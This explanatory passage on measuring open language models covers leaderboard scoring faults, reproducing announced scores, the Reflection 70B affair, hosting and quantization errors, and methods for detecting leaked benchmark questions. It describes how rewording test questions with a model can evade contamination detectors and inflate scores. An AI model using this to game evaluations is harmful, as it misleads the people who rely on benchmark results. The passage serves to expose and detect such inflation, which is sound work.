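Alibaba's Qwen2 72B Instruct ranked first on the new version with an average of 43.02, followed by Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.67. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Five of the old top ten, including these two and Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere, kept fairly stable positions. This is some evidence that the old tests had not been worthless.

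Several models that had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, did respectably on the harder mathematics test, MATH Level 5. Others that had scored high on GSM8K now got almost nothing. MATH Level 5 is much more difficult and required answers in a very specific format, so these low scores don't prove that the models had memorized GSM8K. Hugging Face also noticed that the chat versions of some models did considerably worse at mathematics than their base models. It suggested that some kinds of chat training damage mathematical ability, perhaps by making models too wordy. Eight months later, it found a serious fault in how it had marked MATH Level 5.

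### The mathematics correction

The test had 1,324 problems, and a model was supposed to end each solution with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness searched for those words, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step. If a model put its result in a box or wrote "so it's 1/9", the harness found no answer. It could not interpret many intervals and matrices, and it read the equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 as the number 0. Even when it extracted an answer properly, it could reject 0.333333 where the key had 1/3.

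In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the marking software by changing three lines of code, and re-scored all 3,751 models submitted since June. The average model gained 4.66 points on the test, with about 61 more problems marked correct. Scores rose most in algebra, where answers are often sets of several solutions, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on one algebra section. The mathematics scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled.

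The mathematics test made up a sixth of the overall average, so a typical gain of 4.66 points added less than 0.8 to a model's total, and a gain of 30 points added five. Because overall scores were close together, many models rose 200 places or more in the ranking, although the top four kept their positions. In the middle of the table, a difference of 200 places had therefore been weak evidence of which model was better.

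The leaderboard's mathematics column was meant to measure mathematical ability, but the old marking also tested whether models followed a format. That skill is useful, since a program that passes a model's output to other software may depend on it, but the leaderboard already measured it with IFEval. The faulty marking probably also accounts for part of the chat models' apparent weakness, because a model trained for conversation is more likely to state its result in its own words.

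Hugging Face discovered these problems because Qwen's scores were far below those its developer had reported. A large part of the disagreement came from the software Hugging Face used for testing, which made open models look worse than they were. Readers usually have good reason to trust an independent tester over a company promoting its own model, but the tester's software can also be a source of error.

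### Why the faults came to light

Hugging Face could make these repairs because it worked in public. It tested every model with the same harness and stated the exact version. The user win7785 asked for that version in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, then ran LLaMA 7B with the same code and reported 35.6% on MMLU, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. While Hugging Face was still investigating a problem with DROP, another user worked out from Mistral 7B's output that the harness was reading too much text. The company also published detailed results, and the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds about 7,000 datasets from the leaderboard's first version. Outsiders cannot find errors like these when a developer publishes only a table of scores.

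The leaderboard's code also contained a list of models flagged as suspect, with a link for each to the discussion in which people had raised the problem, as a change by Habib, *flag model*, shows. Anyone could read the accusation and reply to it. Many of the experimental models near the top were merges, some produced by more than 20 successive rounds of merging and fine-tuning. In 2024 Hugging Face added a "maintainer's choice" label to help visitors find models that people actually used.

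Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, written after the release of Falcon 180B in 2023, blamed the companies more than the ranking. It argued that a narrow win on benchmarks probably means something, but that a company damages its reputation by calling its model unequivocally good because it barely took first place. The corrections support this view, since any of them could have erased a narrow lead.

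### Retirement and what came after

The leaderboard stopped accepting submissions on March 13, 2025, by which time the second version held results for 4,576 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the maintainers closed it because its tests did not cover the reasoning and agentic skills of newer models. In January, a user had asked in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* why DeepSeek V3, with 685 billion parameters, was missing. A maintainer replied that the computing cluster was full and evaluations were running slowly. DeepSeek V3 was one of the strongest open models of the time, so the ranking lacked the kind of model that a claim about the frontier would depend on.

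burtenshaw, who announced the retirement on Hugging Face's site, recommended a range of specialized leaderboards run by other groups and welcomed the chance to "share the load". One user replied angrily that those lists only covered models from the big providers, and that independent developers now had nowhere to measure their own work against everyone else's. The complaint was fair. No single tester had replaced the old service of running thousands of submitted models under identical conditions.

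Hugging Face now offers a way to collect scores instead, described in *Community Evals* (February 2026). Each benchmark has its own leaderboard, which gathers results from the pages of individual models. The system began with a shortlist of four benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA were among the first to go live. Each benchmark comes with a specification that lets others repeat the test. Any user can submit a score for any model, and the site keeps a history of the changes.

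These leaderboards can list a developer's own score next to one from a stranger, so it matters who ran the test. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on the company's computing service with a standard tool, while a "community" badge marks a score that someone submitted and the model's owner has not accepted. Owners can also close a submission and hide its result, so the scores on a model's page may be a favorable selection. Even a verified score can be inflated, since Hugging Face says the system will not stop developers from training on the test questions.

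## Reproducing an announced score

Anyone with enough hardware can check an open model's score by running the benchmark again. The tester downloads the exact version of the weights that the developer announced and copies the conditions of the original test as closely as possible. If the developer compared the model with a closed rival, the tester has to run the rival under the same conditions.

### Matching the conditions

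GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. Even so, the four popular evaluation programs that Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares all word the prompt differently. They also use different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

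*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A second setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the software picks only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

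When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model's average scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA-Diamond has so few questions that chance could explain the whole range.

The token budget limits how much the model may write, including its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit.

On agentic tasks, the scaffold matters more than any of these settings. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison cleaner but may suit one model better than another. Using the best available scaffold for each model comes closer to what customers get but is harder to repeat. The computer's memory can matter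 too. Anthropic found that a momentary spike in memory use can abort a task that the model would otherwise have completed.

Finally, the tester should repeat the test with several seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so a new seed usually produces different answers.

### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. HyperWrite had trained it to check its draft answers for mistakes before giving a final one. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes Shumer's claim that the model "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". GPT-4o was then one of the leading closed models.

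Two days later Artificial Analysis reported that the released weights scored no higher on MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B, and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024), Shumer blamed a faulty upload and said HyperWrite's internal version worked better. Artificial Analysis then tested a private API, where it could not tell which model was answering, and got impressive results that were still below the announced ones.

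The Decoder's *Startup aims to open source the world's most capable AI model* (2024) reports that HyperWrite uploaded new weights, but these did significantly worse than the private API. Users also found signs that the API was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and ran the API, denied this. On September 10, Shumer apologized, and Chaudhary admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

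About three weeks later Chaudhary published a post-mortem with the weights, training data and evaluation code. He had found a bug in the code, which mishandled responses from an outside API and inflated some scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the old and new figures, in percent:

| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
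|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| IFEval | 90.1 | 87.6 |

The 4-point drop on GSM8K means six times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had published GPT-4o scores of 76.6% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval, so Reflection's corrected scores no longer beat GPT-4o's on every test.

The bug doesn't explain why the first public weights did so badly. Chaudhary said that he and Shumer had launched the model without checking that other people could download and run it. Nobody could tell from the new files which model the private API had been running, because, as one Reddit user pointed out, a month was long enough to train a new one. Shumer conceded that Reflection "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*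 (2024). Because a company can change the model behind an API at any time, only results from the downloadable weights could have confirmed the original claim.

### How much seeds and settings matter

A score can also drop on a second run because the first was lucky. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine small open models on competition mathematics, with 20 seeds each. Changing only the seed moved scores by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest swings on the 30-question AIME 2024.

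Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Lower temperatures gave steadier but lower scores, so a tester who chooses a temperature of 0 to make the results repeatable may underrate the model. Hardware also mattered, as the same model's AIME scores varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

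Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a test as small as AIME 2024. One model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, averaged 28.7% on it, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from this variation to 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points.

They then re-tested several models that other groups had built from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One was DeepScaleR, whose announcement said in its title that it surpassed OpenAI's closed o1-preview. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested some of the same models, averaging 32 answers to each question. These are the AIME 2024 scores, in percent:

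| Model | Reported by developer | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | – | 28.7 | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's gain shrank from 18 points to 1 or 2 when measured from a starting score of 28.7%. DeepScaleR retained 8 to 10 points of its 14-point gain, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only model in this group to improve robustly across benchmarks. Neither team ran o1-preview, so the claim in DeepScaleR's title remains untested under equal conditions.

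Other results held up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues found consistent gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions written by stronger models. OpenThinker, built this way from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the Qwen model. Some developers had even reported scores too low. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% on AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, for an Nvidia model with a reported score of 79.3%.

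### Weak baselines

A reported gain also depends on the score before training. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had underreported the starting models' scores. One of them, "Spurious Rewards", had drawn attention by reporting that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards.

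The paper scored the untrained model at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. If we count from the higher figure, random rewards added only about 6 points and correct rewards about 13.5. The rest of the reported gains may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the format the harness required, which a better prompt can achieve without training.

A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objected that a better harness might add 15 points both before and after training, leaving the gain intact. Checking this would require running both versions of the model in the same way, but Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' teams had not released their trained weights. They noted that two other papers had also measured the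 untrained model at about 64%. The reader concluded that the criticized papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is fairer than calling the gains false.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers, contains evidence that the low baselines were partly due to prompting. Adding a single solved example to the prompt raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning still produced a higher score, so it had some effect of its own.

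The same mistake can produce a false claim of parity. If a developer tunes the prompt for its own model but runs the closed rival with a generic prompt or too small a token budget, the rival will look weaker than it is.

### Faulty hosting

Testers can also underrate an open model. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many testers pay a hosting company to run the weights and then submit their questions through its API. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score depended on the host.

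Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Others rejected requests because of heavy traffic, and in this experiment Epoch AI marked a question wrong if three retries failed. When requests for gpt-oss went to Amazon's service through an intermediary, the setting for how hard the model should reason was lost, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worst because hosts had not yet fixed the bugs in their services. Early tests of a new release, which attract the most attention, are therefore especially likely to understate the model's ability.

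The errors can be as large as the score gaps people argue about. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by ndurner, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which the larger gpt-oss model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond through Amazon than through the best host. The model's score through Amazon later rose. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API format and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks.

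Moonshot investigated when users reported odd scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of them to the wrong temperature or top-p, and Moonshot then made its own API enforce the right values. It also found widespread differences between its API and other hosts, and released tests to detect them. One test has the model write long solutions to AIME problems, because short benchmarks can miss faults in memory handling and compression. Another checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format. Moonshot has a commercial reason to cast doubt on other hosts, but Epoch AI's experiment supports its main point.

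A normal score on a short test is therefore weak evidence that a host is running a model properly. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how far seven hosted setups departed from a reference and found little detectable link between the size of the departure and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Seven is a small sample, and a departure may be harmless. *DiFR* (2025), which compared hosts of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, treats a large departure as a sign that the host is using a different, though not necessarily worse, configuration.

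The developer's own API is a useful reference, but people who run private benchmarks often avoid it to keep their questions from the developer. Hosting faults may therefore exaggerate the gap most on private tests, which are otherwise the best protection against leaks.

### Compressed weights

People who run models on their own machines usually download a compressed, or quantized, copy. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and quantization reduces each one to between two and eight bits. The software divides the weights into blocks, gives each block a scale, and rounds every weight to one of a few levels, such as one of eight when using three bits.

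In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. They still produced text at normal speed, so a user might have concluded that the models themselves couldn't program. All seven were heavily compressed versions of models with no more than four billion parameters.

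Four of the broken files were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved 80% of the tasks when compressed to four bits. Patodiya rebuilt them from the original weights with the same method and got identical results, which ruled out damaged files. The cause was rounding without calibration. Calibration means running sample text through the model to find where rounding errors matter most, and choosing the scales accordingly. Adding it raised the scores at three of the four compression levels from zero to between 46% and 69%.

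The fourth level did not recover. The same uncalibrated method left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working, so a tester can't predict a failure from the method alone. Failures this severe were rare, but a tester who uses a compressed file should still compare it with a more precise version before blaming the model.

### How CAISI checked its own setup

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took precautions against these errors when it tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. It also followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, top-p, token limits and reasoning effort.

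Before trusting its own results, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. If its scores had been much lower, it would have had reason to check for a fault in its setup or damage from compression. This check takes little work and catches many mistakes, but both tests consist of questions with short final answers, so matching scores cannot rule out a fault that appears only when the model calls tools or works on a long task.

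For its mathematics tests, CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three tests with the prompt, about level with the American models. A drop of even five points would have put it below every other model in CAISI's table on all three. A tester who left out the prompt would have reported a gap in mathematics that came only from formatting or elicitation (how well a tester draws out what a model can do).

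For agentic tasks, CAISI gave all the models the same basic scaffold, except in one hacking test, which used an adapted version. It warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. Comparing its 75.3% for GLM-5.2 with a figure from a closed developer's launch post would therefore exaggerate the gap. The fair comparison is with the 87.1% that CAISI itself measured for Claude Opus 4.8.

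### What a successful reproduction proves

Outsiders can usually reproduce an announced score. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most agreed and that systematic overstatement was rare. Getting the same score from the public weights shows that the developer didn't invent it and that it doesn't depend on a bug in the developer's code or a different model behind an API.

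Reproducing a score does not show how the model achieved it. If the model memorized the answers during training, it will do just as well for an independent tester as for its developer. A real score can also be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. CAISI confirmed Z.ai's two scores but found GLM-5.2 well behind the leading closed models on a private programming test. Even Chaudhary, defending Reflection's corrected results, acknowledged that the model was good at reasoning problems but struggled with creative work and ordinary conversation.

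## Testing for leaked benchmark questions

Reproducing a score can't reveal leaked questions, so testers have to look for traces of those questions in the training data or the model's behavior, or write new questions and see whether the score falls.

### How questions get into training data

Most leaks require no bad intent, because developers pre-train models on text copied from the web, where people post benchmark questions, often with solutions. For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues searched several training sets for the 164 problems in HumanEval. They found reworded versions of 31 problems (19%) in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of public code.

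Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, can also include test questions. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises from an OpenAI model, contained near-copies of 21 HumanEval problems. One is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. That exercise is so common that the OpenAI model could have produced it without being trained on HumanEval, but a model trained on CodeAlpaca is still trained on a test problem.

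People often build fine-tuning sets by combining older ones, so a leak in one set can spread to many. Yang and colleagues found that 79 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, had a near-copy in MATH's official training set. MathInstruct, which builds on MATH and other sources, had near-copies of 769. A merged model can also inherit a leak from any of the models combined to make it.

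A developer can also include test questions on purpose, though finding them in a training set rarely shows whether the leak was deliberate. Hiding them is easy. Yang and colleagues wrote a short program that uses a model such as GPT-4 to reword a question, checks whether a detection tool still recognizes it, and tries again if it does.

### Searching the training data

The most common check looks for runs of words or characters that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. OpenAI used 13 words in a row as its threshold for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The search is fast and doesn't require the model, but it requires the training data. It can raise false alarms, for example when two different algebra questions both end with the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. It also misses reworded questions.

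To find out how much this matters, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on reworded test questions. These are the scores of the versions with 13 billion parameters, in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

These scores put the small models about level with GPT-4, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Searching for ten shared words in a row caught none of the reworded questions in the researchers' detection tests. Llama 2 13B also scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on Chinese translations of the questions and options.

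This was an extreme case, because the MMLU models trained on the reworded questions 16 times. A question that a web crawl picks up by accident may appear only a few times among trillions of tokens, and would probably raise the score much less. The experiment shows that a weak model can reach a frontier score in a way that word matching would not detect, but not that any particular developer has done this.

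Searching by meaning catches more leaked questions. Software can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flag training texts whose embeddings are close to a test question's. It is hard to decide how close counts as a match, because a threshold that works for algebra questions fails for sociology questions. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to shortlist possible matches, then asked GPT-4 whether each pair was the same question. On reworded and translated questions, this method achieved an F1 score of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. But few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom use either kind of search.

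### Asking the model to finish a question

Another test requires only the model. The tester enters the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether the model writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They cut off one MATH-500 question after "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" and then solved the problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

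The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

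Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of the text. This is strong evidence of a leak because Llama's low scores show that the missing text is hard to guess, and the Qwen models could not complete questions from the two 2025 tests, which came out after the models did. Without such comparisons, a tester could mistake good guesses for memory, since even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions exactly when it saw 80% of each one.

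A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that learned from a reworded copy won't necessarily reproduce the original wording. A chat model may also respond with a request for the rest of the question instead of continuing it. Even a positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway.

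### Comparing probabilities

With open weights, a tester can also calculate the probability a model assigns to a question's text. One way is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, as EleutherAI's harness did for whole answers on MMLU, and divide by the number of characters. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But they also assign high probabilities to plain, predictable text, so the tester needs a comparison, such as a reworded version of each question with the same meaning. If the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the original wording, the original was probably in its training data.

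Testers can also change the order of the questions. A benchmark is usually a file in which the order has no meaning, so a model that never saw the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 100. This test can miss a leak if the developer shuffled the questions or if they came from separate web pages.

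Two papers from 2026 give reason for caution about such methods. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* examined detection in models that had gone through several stages of fine-tuning, as most released models have. The methods succeeded in only 201 of 335 cases (60%) and did worse when the leak was in specialized fine-tuning data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* reports evidence that the signals these methods rely on become much less informative at the scale of pre-training.

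Reinforcement learning can erase the probability signals. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a method for this situation. The tester has the model answer a question and then write an alternative answer that critiques the first. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern both times, it may be reciting a memorized solution.

Given these limits, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about the tester's method and access. That result is not evidence that the training data was clean.

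### Writing a matched new test

The most direct way to test for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's score drops. This works without the training data or the model's probabilities. It also measures how well the model does on questions it has not seen, which is what a buyer most wants to know. However, writing new questions is expensive, and it is difficult to make the two tests equally hard.

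GSM1k is a new version of GSM8K, the test of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI, a data-labeling company, spent about $180,000 on the people who wrote and checked it. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote new problems with that number of steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then dropped 170 of those so that the sizes of the answers would match those in GSM8K.

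Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k was no harder. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both tests, but both were too weak for this to be a demanding check.

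The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns give the change from GSM8K to GSM1k with the standard prompt and with a different one.

| Model | Weights | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | open | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Phi-2 | open | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | open | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
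| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | open | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | open | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 89.8 | 89.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Scores fell for almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models. They fell less consistently for the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. Scores for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models fell little or not at all with the standard prompt.

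Only some of the apparent ties with closed models held up on the new test, GSM1k. Llama 3 8B was within a point of GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K but six points behind on GSM1k. Llama 3 70B was level with GPT-4 Turbo on both tests.

However, the results depended heavily on the prompt. With the other prompt, Llama 3 8B was less than a point behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM1k. DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other, and only with the other prompt did it score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found that the same families tended to score lower on GSM1k with both prompts, so the results are more reliable for families than for single models.

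The researchers also tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma's published training data included a few GSM8K questions, but its score barely dropped. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, assigned the text a fairly low probability but dropped 7.2 points. Its training had used a second model to reward good solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the questions.

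Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for the frontier models' steady scores. The developers may have been more careful about leaks, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that a leak made little difference. The researchers leaned toward the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have protected only that model. But greater size does not always protect a model from the effects of a leak. *Beyond the Black Box* describes an experiment in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination.

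A drop also doesn't mean a model can't reason. Phi-2 solved about half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

### Interpreting a drop

Suppose an open model scores 80% on 1,000 old questions and 72% on 1,000 matched new ones. The drop is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3 to 11.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

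Suppose memorized answers caused the whole 8-point drop. A model with a true success rate of 72% would have solved 72% of the leaked questions anyway, so only the other 28% added to its score. It would need to have memorized 0.08/0.28, or about 29%, of the old test. That is a larger share than Yang and colleagues found in any dataset they searched, although they searched only samples of the biggest ones. A drop this large is a reason to look for other causes as well as a leak.

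A model may score lower on new questions than on the old test even if no test questions leaked. The new questions may be harder, or their answer key may contain more mistakes. The harness may fail to read some of the model's answers to the new ones. The developer may also have trained the model on problems similar to the old ones, or released whichever of several versions did best on the old test.

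Running a second model that is known to be clean helps separate these causes. If its score falls from 80% to 77%, the new test is probably about 3 points harder, which leaves 5 points to explain. But this figure depends on four scores instead of two, so its standard error rises to about 2.6 points if we treat them as independent. The interval now runs from −0.2 to 10.2, so the evidence of a leak is no longer conclusive. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow the interval.

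The cause of a drop in score matters less for judging a claim of parity. If a closed model scored 80% on the old test and 79% on the new one, and the open model scored 72% on the new one, the closed model is seven points ahead on new questions, whether or not the old ones leaked.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a model for correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, instead assigned rewards by coin flip, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained the 21.4 points on MATH-500 mentioned earlier. When they rewarded only wrong answers, its score rose by 24.1 points. Llama models and Ai2's OLMo mostly gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, or got worse.

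A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain was already in the model. Researchers disagree about what that was.

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had memorized answers and that the training made it better at retrieving them. To test this, they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. The results of Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, all the rewards other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. One weakness of the arithmetic experiment is that it differed from MATH-500 in more than the absence of leaks. It also used a different kind of problem and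 gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

Shao and colleagues instead point to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it, and these answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without the extra training. The model also kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which recalling the original answers would not explain.

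A limit in the training method could explain why random rewards strengthen an existing habit. To keep training stable, the method caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically at 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be, so it has no effect. Random updates then tend to favor tokens that were already likely. Shao and colleagues give this as the explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper. It is compatible with a leak, because the likely tokens could belong to a memorized answer or to Python code.

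In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this account. They calculate that the limit's effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the gain may also come from the low baseline that Chandak and colleagues criticized. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did considerably better without the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain was the model adapting to that format.

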